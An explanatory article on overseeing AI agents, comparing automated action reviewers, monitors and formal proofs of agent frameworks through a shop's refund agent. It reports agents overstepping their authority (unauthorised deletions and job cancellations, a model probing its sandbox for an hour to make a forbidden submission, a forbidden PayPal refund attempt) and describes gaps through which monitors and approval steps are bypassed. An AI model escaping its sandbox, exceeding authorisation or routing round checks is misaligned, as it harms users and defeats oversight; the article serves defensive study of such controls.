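This reviewer reads the user's messages, tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything. It could therefore notice the gift card, but it would also read whatever a fraudster had written in the delivery notes. The results of Anthropic's test supported leaving this material out, but the test measured overeager coding actions, where the reviewer rarely needs tool results. The trade-off could well be different for refunds.

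Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A developer can override a denial, but the override allows only one retry of that exact action, and the retry goes back to the reviewer.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask in three, so it interrupted people three times instead of 720.

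On synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks. The second figure covers only remote code execution, stolen secrets and uploads to outside servers. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block. They may be right, but then the score depends a good deal on what the testers count as dangerous. They also warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security or protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

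A shop cannot just turn on either product for its refund agent. OpenAI notes that applications built with its Agents SDK do not inherit Auto-review, so the shop would have to build its own reviewer and measure that reviewer's errors.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic published error rates for each stage of auto mode in March 2026:

| Stage | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
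|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only actions the filter has flagged, so it can clear actions but cannot flag new ones. Adding it can therefore only lower the false-alarm rate and raise the miss rate. Whether it is worth adding depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous, the filter alone would stop about nine of them along with 849 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop about eight, along with 40 harmless ones. Anthropic would thus miss roughly one more dangerous action but avoid about 800 false alarms, which might otherwise drive users to turn the reviewer off. About five in six of the remaining blocks would still be mistakes, but these are tolerable because the agent usually has to retry only once after each.

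The 17% miss rate is about nine actions out of 52, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of actions, and Anthropic does not explain why; it may be an average over several runs. A bigger problem is that all 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a model to spot, the true miss rate is above 17%.

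In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the change's history on the server. In other cases it wrongly relied on an earlier approval of a similar action. The refund agent made the same mistake with the coffee machine by treating last month's approval as sufficient. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

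### Results from August 2026

In the study of 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89% (95% interval about 87% to 91%). These commands were clearly dangerous, whereas judging the 52 overeager actions often depended on what a user had meant, so the higher block rate doesn't necessarily reflect a better reviewer. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If the study repeated a small number of them, the interval is too narrow.

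Apollo Research's test is better evidence of improvement because it compared two versions of auto mode on the same synthetic attacks, which Apollo inserted into records of real coding sessions. The newer version missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%. Those figures combine attacks Anthropic had studied with attacks it had never seen. If the older version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the newer one missed about 8% of them, which would mean the improvement wasn't limited to attacks Anthropic had studied.

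Anthropic made this progress mainly by giving the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains uncommitted work. The attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted, and the company warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. It did not publish the number of attacks.

### What a person adds to the reviewer

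It might seem safest to use both a person and an automated reviewer. Anthropic's figures make it possible to work out how much this would have helped in its study:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command runs only when both allow it, the pair stops 943 commands, or 89.6%. Auto mode alone stops 89.0%, so the person adds little more than half a percentage point. If their errors had been independent, the pair would have stopped

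1 − (116/1,053) × (910/1,053) = 90.5%.

The gain would have been small either way because the testers refused so few commands. But the testers' errors do overlap with auto mode's. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked and only 5.2% of those it allowed, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. Some commands probably look harmless to both people and models.

A more attentive person would catch more of the dangerous actions that auto mode misses. If she caught 60% of all dangerous actions, as Yan's participants did, she and auto mode together would miss about 4.4% if their errors were independent, and more if they tended to miss the same actions. This calculation doesn't include the possibility that she might pay less attention once she knew a model was checking the same actions.

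Letting a person overrule the reviewer could allow many more dangerous commands through. The testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked. If each block had instead produced an ordinary approval prompt, and the testers had made the same choices, only 137 of the 1,053 commands would have been stopped. Auto mode does return control to a person after three consecutive blocks. That person will presumably look more carefully than a tester facing a routine prompt, but Anthropic has not published how often people approve dangerous actions at that point.

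### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions.

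The main difficulty is that these are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, with serious unintended harm in 63. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally harmful. Something like this could happen if blocked attempts in auto mode tended to trigger flags.

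Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so the manual sessions may have involved more systems where serious harm was possible. Many manual sessions may also have had little review, because standing permissions let commands run without a prompt. If the grading model had the same blind spots as the automated reviewer, it would have missed some of the harm that auto mode let through.

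The comparison is probably biased against auto mode in at least one way, because Anthropic says that auto mode lets Claude work for longer, and longer sessions give an agent more opportunities to do damage. The results are consistent with auto mode being safer, but they can't show how much safer, or even that the mode caused the difference. Assigning the mode at random and counting harm in all sessions would be a much better test.

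### Why an independent test found 81% missed

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 system-maintenance requests, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting old files. They varied how explicit each request was, how many items it could cover and whether it concerned a high-impact system. They also decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to change. In one case, the user asked the agent to cancel her job for ticket 4812, and the queue contained similarly named jobs that it had to leave alone.

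The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised changes. With auto mode on, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% without any permission checks, a difference of about four tasks.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions | Missed |
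|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, synthetic data leaks (March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research, after the changes (August) | Not published | 7% |
| Anthropic, commands shown to testers (August) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic, real overeager actions (March) | 52 | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests (April) | 142 | 81% |

Part of the gap comes from file edits inside the project, which auto mode does not review. They made up 93 of the 253 changes, including 51 of the unauthorised ones. Anthropic's reason for exempting such edits is sound for source code, but in this test some of the files were the live records of jobs and stored data. Counting only the actions that reached it, the reviewer still missed 64 of 91 (70.3%), so unreviewed edits explain a fairly small part of the gap.

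The kind of danger probably explains more. An attempt to send passwords to an unknown website looks bad whoever asked for it. Cancelling a job is routine, and the only thing wrong with it may be that the job belongs to somebody else. The reviewer often can't detect this, because Anthropic removes the tool results that show the job's owner from its input. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when it had too little information about the environment. Ji and colleagues' requests met both conditions.

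The mix of tasks also affected the result, but not enough to change the conclusion. Deleting old files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, but auto mode also missed 37 of the 58 unauthorised changes in the other tasks. Ji and colleagues used a Claude model to decide which actions were unauthorised, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. They tested the version of auto mode available in April, before the improvements that Anthropic reported in August, and say that the 81% and 17% figures are not directly comparable.

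An 81% miss rate is therefore a poor estimate for everyday coding. It may be a better estimate than 11% for the refund agent, whose likely mistakes are an otherwise normal payment to the wrong card or an otherwise normal refund on the wrong order.

### Commands whose effects are hidden

A reviewer also may not know what a command will do. A command that runs a project's build script might delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on the script.

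*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked the agent to run also deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode, compared with 71.6% when an agent ran without approval. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. The researchers used the official Claude Code program but ran both the agent and the reviewer on other companies' models, so the results apply more to auto mode's design than to Anthropic's product. The runs without approval also used a different agent framework, which could account for some of the difference.

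Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox with no network connection. It records what changed and gives the reviewer a short report. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper, keeping the same agent and reviewer models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden effects and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the broader set.

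The report reduced mistaken blocks, which making the reviewer stricter could not have done. A reviewer model in the researchers' own framework blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions of the hidden-effect tasks without the report and 1.0% with it. Independent tests may find a smaller benefit, because Wu, Chen and colleagues built both Caper and this set of tasks, and none of their tests included an attacker who adapted to the system.

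Caper also depends on being able to undo an action, so it can't be used to try a refund with the real payment service. The refund agent needs a trial run less than a coding agent that can run any command would, because the arguments of `issue_refund` already include the amount and payment method.

### Monitoring the whole sequence of actions

A reviewer that judges one call at a time could approve all three $150 payments in the split armchair refund, because the harm is visible only when the payments are considered together.

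OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem with an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one run, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but a benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox and then made the submission. In another run, it kept pursuing private solutions to a problem after a check had blocked its first attempt. OpenAI paused internal access to the model.

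Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that checks the run in progress for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported in July 2026 that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was of low severity.

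OpenAI gave no figures for this test or for false alarms. It had also retrained the model, and the model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replay, so the result does not show how much the monitor contributed. The judgement of severity is also debatable, because one of the misses was a command that timed out but would otherwise have killed every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine.

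Reading the whole run gives a monitor more evidence, but language models handle longer transcripts less reliably. OpenAI reports reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. A monitor may also need to see part of a harmful sequence before recognising it, by which time the first $150 has left the shop's account. For the split refund, a rule on the order's total would be more dependable because it doesn't rely on a model to interpret the transcript.

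## What a formal guarantee consists of

Code can enforce a limit on an order's total refunds without interpreting any text, but it can still have bugs. The shop might test it on a thousand orders and miss the one on which it fails. A formal guarantee is instead a proof that every behaviour of a modelled system meets a stated rule, under stated assumptions.

### The four parts

The *specification* is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. "Refunds go only to the original payment method" is nearly exact, but someone still has to decide what it means when a customer paid partly by gift card and partly by Visa.

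The *system model* is a mathematical description of the software's possible states and how each tool call changes them. It is separate from the language model.

The *proof* shows that no behaviour of the system model breaks the specification. A program such as Dafny or Lean checks every step, so it doesn't matter much who wrote the proof.

The *trusted base* is everything the proof does not cover but that must be correct for the proof to hold in the deployed system. For the refund agent, it would include the payment service, which might send money to a different card from the one in the request.

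A valid proof is of little use if the specification or system model is too narrow. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a software library that a tool can prove free of crashes for every input up to 64 megabytes, but the proof covers only one sequence of calls to the library. The library's rules also allow a program to read twice from the same handle, which makes the library read memory out of bounds.

### Anderson's reference monitor

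The idea of a small checkpoint that people can verify is much older than language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. Physical barriers could keep outsiders away, but a malicious user with a legitimate account might write a program that took control of the operating system. The proposed defence was a *reference monitor*, which compares every attempt to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. The mechanism must meet three conditions:

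- Every attempt passes through it, so nothing can bypass it. This is now usually called complete mediation.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed this test. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check for most of the work the operating system did on the program's behalf. Treating the operating system as part of the monitor would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many for anyone to analyse completely.

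Anderson thought certification should rest on a proof that the design is secure and a demonstration that the working system matches the design, rather than on attempted break-ins. Every known team that had tried to break into such systems had succeeded, and a failed attempt would only have left the system's security unknown.

### An approval step against the three conditions

An ordinary approval step similarly holds a refund until someone authorises it, but it often fails the first condition. The refund agent could bypass it by finding the payment service's password. Calls that run in parallel create a less obvious gap. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that in all five tested frameworks with an approval step before execution, another action in the same step could take effect during the pause. Suppose the model requests the $450 armchair refund and a confirmation email in one turn.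 The supervisor thinks the whole agent is paused, but only the refund is waiting, and the customer may read that her money is on its way before the supervisor has decided.

Whether an agent can tamper with the step depends on its tools. None of the refund agent's three functions can edit the shop's code or settings. A coding agent that runs commands on the same machine as its framework might be able to change the file that lists which tools need approval. This is a realistic concern, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident replaced part of the system that executed their tool calls.

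The third condition has to be assessed separately for the software and the supervisor. A few lines of code can check for a recorded approval of order 7314 for $450, and someone could prove those lines correct, but nobody can analyse the supervisor completely. A proof could therefore establish that no refund above $200 is issued without a matching approval, which is all that rule 1 requires, but not that the supervisor was right to approve it. It could establish who approved the refund only if the application identifies people reliably, as Anderson's concept assumes.

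### Treating the language model as arbitrary

A proof about an agent can't rely on an exact description of what its language model will do, because nobody can give one. Moon and Varshney therefore assume nothing about the language model's choices. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, they declare the language model as a procedure with no body that returns an action. Because Dafny has no code to inspect, it must allow for every value that the action type permits. Programmers call this technique *havoc* semantics.

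The proof therefore applies whether the model is overeager, mistaken, obeying a fraudster's note or deliberately looking for a way around the rule, because all it can do at this boundary is produce a sequence of actions. Unlike a count of clean runs, the proof also still holds after a model update, because it doesn't depend on the old version's training or intentions. However, it covers only rules that can be enforced at the boundary.

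### The theorem

Moon and Varshney compare two descriptions of the framework. The *abstract system* is short and easy to prove safe, while the *implementation* describes in more detail how the framework operates. In each, the framework starts in some state, receives an action, produces an event and moves to a new state. An event may be an external effect, such as a payment, or "no effect" if the framework refuses the action. Both systems must respond to every action.

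Let *s* and *e* be a state and an event of the abstract system, and let *t* and *f* be a state and an event of the implementation. Both receive the same action *a*, and a prime marks the state after a step. The symbol ~ means that two states, or two events, correspond. The policy is a condition on each step, written *P*(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) for the abstract system and *Q*(*t*, *a*, *f*, *t*′) for the implementation. The theorem has four premises:

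1. *Abstract safety.* For every sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, …, every step of the abstract system satisfies *P*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁).
2. *Matching start.* The initial states correspond: *s*₀ ~ *t*₀.
3. *Matching steps.* If *s* ~ *t* and the implementation can respond to *a* with event *f* and new state *t*′, the abstract system can respond to the same *a* with some *e* and *s*′ such that *e* ~ *f* and *s*′ ~ *t*′.
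4. *Matching policies.* For each such pair of steps, *P*(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) implies *Q*(*t*, *a*, *f*, *t*′).

The conclusion is that *Q*(*t*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *f*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ₊₁) holds at every step of every run of the implementation, regardless of what chose the actions. When premises 2 to 4 hold, the implementation *refines* the abstract system. So if the abstract system is safe for every sequence of actions and the implementation refines it, every modelled effect obeys the policy.

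Any run of the implementation starts in a state that matches the abstract initial state, and each of its steps has a matching abstract step with the same action, so by induction the whole run has an abstract counterpart. Abstract safety covers every sequence of actions, so every step of the counterpart satisfies *P*. By the last premise, the original run then satisfies *Q*.

This has the same structure as Anderson's certification, with one proof about the design and another connecting the design to something closer to the working system.

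### Applying it to refund rule 2

For rule 2, let pay(*s*, *o*) be the payment method on record for order *o* in state *s*. The policy *P* requires that if *e* is a refund on order *o* to payment method *m*, then *m* = pay(*s*, *o*).

The abstract system can be very simple. When it receives a call to `issue_refund`, it compares *m* with pay(*s*, *o*). If they match, it produces the refund; otherwise, it produces "no effect". No other action produces a refund. Proving abstract safety then takes only a few cases, however many orders, amounts and cards there are, so the proof can cover an unlimited number of actions, which no number of test runs can do.

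In the case of the $989.70 tablet, the event is "no effect", because the credit card does not match the gift card on record.

The implementation takes more work because it has to query a database, handle errors and retry failed payments. Suppose the code accepts whatever card the agent names when an order's payment field is blank. It can then produce a refund that the abstract system cannot match, so the third premise fails and Dafny rejects the proof. A tester would find this bug only by trying an order with a blank payment field.

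Dafny cannot detect that a specification differs from what the shop meant. Suppose the shop later adds an `update_order` tool that can change the payment method on record. The agent could replace the gift card with a credit card and issue the refund. Both steps satisfy *P*, because the refund goes to the method now on record. To capture rule 2, the specification would have to refer to the method the customer originally used, and the proof would have to show that no action can alter the record of that method.

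The policy also does not require the shop to pay anyone, so a framework that refused every refund would satisfy it. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) therefore treats safety and useful work as separate properties. Its system can certify that a change to an agent's permissions leaves every previously allowed workflow possible, but this does not make the change safe. In one example, raising the limit on sending a report preserved every workflow but also let the agent send the report twice.

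### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied their theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow workflow is a graph of nodes, each of which does some work and produces an action. The dispatch loop then follows the connection labelled with that action to the next node. The proof covers this loop for an interface with four types of action, and it establishes three rules:

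- The agent reads files only inside a designated workspace.
- It calls only tools on an allowlist.
- It takes no more than a fixed number of steps.

A pipeline using the language models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 did much of the proof engineering. It explored the code, wrote the specifications and proofs, and revised the proofs that failed. Moon and Varshney ran it four times on two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Each run used between 1.6 million and 3.4 million tokens. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. It also compiled the verified code to Python. When the researchers tested the Python code with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

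This is a universal claim about a small working program, but the rules are coarse. The allowlist restricts which tools the agent may call but not the arguments it passes to them. If `issue_refund` were on the list, the proved policy would allow a refund to any card, so enforcing rule 2 would require a separate policy and proof.

What the proof guarantees also depends on how the file rule is worded. The published lemma requires each path to start with the workspace's root. Read literally, this would accept `/workspace/../payroll`, which leads to a folder outside the workspace. Unless other code resolves such paths before the check, the proof could hold while the agent reads the payroll files.

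### Rules that are true of nothing

"Every refund today went to the right card" is true on a day with no refunds. Logicians call such statements vacuously true, and they are particularly dangerous in specifications because they can be proved without restricting anything.

Moon and Varshney took precautions against this. In the pipeline's normal mode, the language model that wrote the safety properties had no access to the framework's code, so it could not just restate what the code already did. Each specification then had to pass three checks. One confirmed that Dafny could parse the specification and that its types were consistent. Another removed the substance of the proof and required Dafny to reject what remained, because a specification that needs no real proof imposes no requirement. The last inserted a plausible mistake into the proof and required Dafny to reject the altered proof.

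A vacuous rule still passed all three. In the document workflow, the important effect was adding a document to the list `docs_read`, which should have contained only approved documents. The template for the safety properties had no `docs_read` list, but it had one called `tool_calls`. In the normal mode, the pipeline treated reading a document as a tool call and proved a meaningful rule, although the rule referred to `tool_calls` rather than `docs_read`.

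For comparison, Moon and Varshney also gave the pipeline the code. This time it left `tool_calls` empty and proved that everything in that list was allowed, so the proof put no restriction on which documents the agent read. The generated specification included a comment that the workflow had no tool allowlist. The gates did not detect the problem because they tested a different part of the proof.

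The shop could make the same mistake by proving that every entry in a list called `refunds` has the right payment method while its code records refunds in `payments`, leaving `refunds` empty. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each list is non-empty in at least one reachable state. This would catch the shop's mistake, but not a rule that covers only some refunds.

Ordinary checks can be vacuous too. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined the checks that decide whether an agent has finished its task. They found 47 vacuous ones in their own catalogue, in code that had passed review and shipped. Some agents could have passed by deleting the file the check was supposed to examine. One check was meant to catch invented legal citations, but its search pattern was built from known citations, so it never examined a fabricated case from an unfamiliar source.

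The repaired checks rejected all 209 deliberately damaged outputs in a test, but accepted 23.3% of outputs that Bhardwaj and colleagues then damaged in new ways. The earlier result mostly showed that the checks could handle the kinds of damage used to improve them.

### The tool interface and the trusted base

Moon and Varshney's guarantee applies to a deployed agent only if every external effect the agent can cause passes through the typed interface. They call this *effect exclusivity*, and it is essentially Anderson's first condition. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes a similar assumption in its proofs, and gives a browser outside the monitor's control as a case where its assumptions fail.

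A general shell tool can satisfy the assumption and still make the guarantee much less useful. Suppose the shop adds `run_command`, which accepts any text, to the allowlist. The agent still calls only allowlisted tools, but one of those calls could delete the order database. The proof remains valid but no longer rules out much of what the shop wants to prevent. Moon and Varshney propose giving agents narrow interfaces, which suits a refund agent much better than a coding agent.

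*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep the shell tool while constraining its effects. Like Caper, it first runs each command against a temporary layer over the file system. It records the command's requests to the operating system and holds back network traffic. From this record it infers actions such as copying or uploading a file, and it makes the changes permanent only if a formal policy allows those actions. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them. This causes some false alarms but makes leaks harder to hide.

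On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack the researchers counted as in scope, with false-alarm rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. They excluded attacks whose effects Tether cannot trace, such as database queries, and attacks that break no rule about the flow of data. Proofs in Lean can establish properties of the policy, but the step that infers a command's effects, the operating system's kernel, the tracing software and the network proxy are all part of the trusted base, meaning they are assumed to work correctly.

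PocketFlow's trusted base includes the parser that turns the language model's text into a typed action, but a proof of rule 2 doesn't depend on the parser reading that text correctly. If the parser misread a $45 refund as $450, the result would still be a valid action, and the proof would cover every valid action. The money would go to the right card, but the amount would be wrong. A parser that ran part of the model's text as code would be much more dangerous, because it could cause an effect before the check.

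The trusted base also includes Dafny's checker and compiler, the Python runtime, the operating system and the hardware. The policy belongs there too, because a proof cannot show that the shop wrote down the rule it intended.

A guarantee may also fail to cover calls made at the same time. Moon and Varshney's system model leaves out concurrency, and Shivakumar and colleagues assume that calls arrive one at a time. Suppose the shop limits the total refunded on an order to $200, and the agent requests two $150 refunds at once. If the framework runs both checks before it records either payment, both find a total of zero and pass. A system model that handles one call at a time does not include this case, so a proof based on it cannot rule it out. Parallel calls also defeated the approval steps in Khan's tests. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* requires the framework to put parallel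 calls in some order and have the monitor decide them one by one. In the refund example, the framework would also have to reserve the first $150 before checking the second call.

The operating system can help enforce complete mediation. Khan built a gate outside the agent framework that must release each effect before it happens. If developers only wrap each tool in code that contacts the gate, a tool they forget to wrap runs unchecked, and nobody may notice. If the operating system instead lets the tool's process connect only to the gate, that tool fails when it tries to reach the payment service, so the shop discovers the mistake before an unchecked payment goes through.

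### seL4's exclusions

seL4, a small operating-system kernel, is a useful comparison because its developers have verified far more of the underlying software. Their proof reaches the kernel's C code and, on some processors, the binary code that runs. They still publish a list of exclusions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof takes for granted about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and correctly working hardware. It also assumes that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak excludes leaks through timing.

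The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct. On supported processors, an automatic tool now removes that assumption by verifying the compiler's output. PocketFlow's guarantee still depends on its compiler and on an operating-system kernel, the kind of software that seL4's developers set out to verify.

seL4's developers argue that an explicit list of assumptions is an advantage, because reviewers can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of thousands of lines. That is convincing for 340 lines of assembly code. It is less convincing for PocketFlow, where a single item on the list can be an entire operating system.

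Users can also misunderstand what a proof covers even when all its assumptions hold. seL4's overview of its proofs warns that people may expect kernel behaviour that the proved properties do not include.

### Proofs of larger systems

Moon and Varshney describe their work as, to their knowledge, the first deductive verification of an agent framework. That is their own claim, in a workshop paper. They leave larger frameworks such as LangChain to future work, and no proof of a whole framework on that scale seems to have appeared since. Other researchers have proved properties of particular components and left the rest trusted or tested:

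| Work | What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Shivakumar and colleagues | Functions in a core that checks each tool call | Translation and dispatch in Python, the compiler, the tools' behaviour, and whether a reviewer judged well |
| Khan | A model of the gate's core | An end-to-end proof that the running code matches the model, and whether every effect reaches the gate |
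| Bhardwaj and colleagues | That a run ends, and that it reports success only after a recorded check | The rest of the engine, and whether the check was right |

Proofs vary a good deal in how closely they are connected to the running code. Shivakumar and colleagues run the same Lean functions they proved properties about. Khan compared the gate's model with its deployed code over 12 million operations and found no differences, which is strong test evidence but not a proof. *PerMIT* (2026) contains theorems in Lean about an agent's stored memory, but relies on a written argument to connect the Lean version with the system described in the paper.

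Companies can also deploy a system before its proofs are ready. *GraphFlow* (2026) reports a year-long clinical pilot of a workflow system whose formal semantics and proof checking were still in development. The pilot may provide good evidence about the system's reliability, but that evidence comes from operation rather than proof.

Even a partial proof can reveal bugs. While verifying the gate, Khan discovered that when two runs used the same identifier for an action, one run's pending action could silently replace the other's. In a shop, this could have removed a customer's refund from the supervisor's queue without anyone rejecting it.

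## Formal rules checked before each tool call

Developers who cannot prove their whole framework correct can still write their rules in logic and have a small program, called a monitor, check every tool call against them while the agent runs. This is called runtime verification. If the monitor checks a call before the tool runs, it can block a forbidden call as well as report it.

### Rule 1 in temporal logic

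Rule 1 allows no refund above $200 without prior approval of that order and amount. The refund request alone is not enough to decide whether a call complies, because the approval is an earlier event. Temporal logic has operators for referring to earlier events. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use a version called metric first-order temporal logic. In that notation, rule 1 is

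□ ∀*o*, *a*. (refund(*o*, *a*) ∧ *a* > 200 → ◆ approved(*o*, *a*)).

The symbol □ means "at every step", ∀*o*, *a* means "for every order and amount", and ◆ means "at some point so far". Here are two short runs, one permitted and one forbidden:

| Step | Armchair, order 7314 | Coffee machine, order 5821 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | read(7314) | approved(4410, 340) |
| 2 | approved(7314, 450) | read(5821) |
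| 3 | refund(7314, 450) | refund(5821, 340) |

For this rule, the monitor needs to store only the order number and amount of each approval. In the armchair run, it stores (7314, 450) at step 2 and finds the same pair when the model requests the refund, so it allows the call. In the coffee-machine run, the only stored pair is (4410, 340), from last month's refund. This doesn't match the requested (5821, 340), so the monitor refuses the call before any money is refunded.

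As written, the rule never forgets an approval, so the agent could refund the armchair twice. To allow only one payment per approval, the shop can use the operator S, "since":

refund(*o*, *a*) ∧ *a* > 200 → ● (¬refund(*o*, *a*) S approved(*o*, *a*)).

This condition requires that no refund of that amount has been issued on that order since the approval. The symbol ● means "at the previous step". Without it, the refund under review would itself violate the condition.

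The word "metric" refers to time limits. If the events have timestamps in hours, ◆[0, 24] accepts only approvals from the last 24 hours. Rules can also be based on counts. Kekatos and colleagues wrote one that flags the third time a device operates within six hours. A limit on an order's total refunds works in a similar way.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

A monitor can act only on what has happened so far. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Fred Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that works by stopping a run can enforce a rule only if every violation can be detected after a finite number of steps and nothing later in the run can undo it. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Rule 1 is a safety property because an unapproved refund breaks it immediately, and a later approval doesn't change that.

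"Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it" is not a safety property. However long a customer has waited, the refund could still arrive tomorrow, so there is never a moment when the shop has definitely broken the rule. A 14-day deadline would let a monitor detect a violation on day 15, but blocking tool calls would not pay the customer.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses planning to check some rules that require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. Before the agent calls any tool, a language model writes a plan as a graph of steps and conditions, and the proof checker Dafny tests it against the rules. The plan passes only if every path to completion includes the required action, and the system checks again for unmet obligations when the task ends. This works for tasks with a definite end, but it can't help if the agent crashes before reading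 the file.

Schneider's condition also excludes rules that compare different runs. For example, a monitor that sees only one run cannot determine whether an email to one customer depends on another customer's data, because that requires knowing what the agent would have written if the data had been different. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding the email once the agent has read the other customer's record.

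Even a safety property is enforceable only if software can recognise a violation. Rule 4 is arguably a safety property, since the agent cannot take back a lie the customer has read, but no program reliably identifies misleading messages. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports this limit in a monitor for tool calls. In customer-service and travel tests, attacks whose harm lay in the wording of the reply succeeded 41.0% of the time without the monitor and 30.2% with it.

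### Rules written by hand

In AgentSpec, a rule language for agents, a developer specifies a trigger, a condition and a response. For rule 1, the trigger could be a call to `issue_refund`, the condition could be an amount above $200 without a matching approval, and the response could be a refusal. Progent, a similar system, restricts which tools an agent may call and with which arguments.

Companies can also use policy engines built for ordinary access control. One is Cedar, Amazon's policy language, which is also used in AgentCore, the company's service for running agents. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) note that Cedar's evaluation algorithm is formally verified. They also say such engines are designed mainly for decisions based on identity, group membership and the attributes of a resource. To enforce rule 1 this way, the shop's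 own code would have to look up the approval and pass it to the engine with the request. The verification does not cover that code, so a faulty lookup could still let an unapproved refund through.

A hand-written rule can differ from the policy it is meant to enforce. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) formalised a retail policy that allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its instructions forbade it. Their system blocked the refund by comparing the payment method with the order record. But their formal rule also accepts any payment method whose name contains `gift_card`. Unless another check establishes whose card it is, the agent could send a refund to a stranger's gift card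 without breaking the rule.

### Translating a written policy into rules

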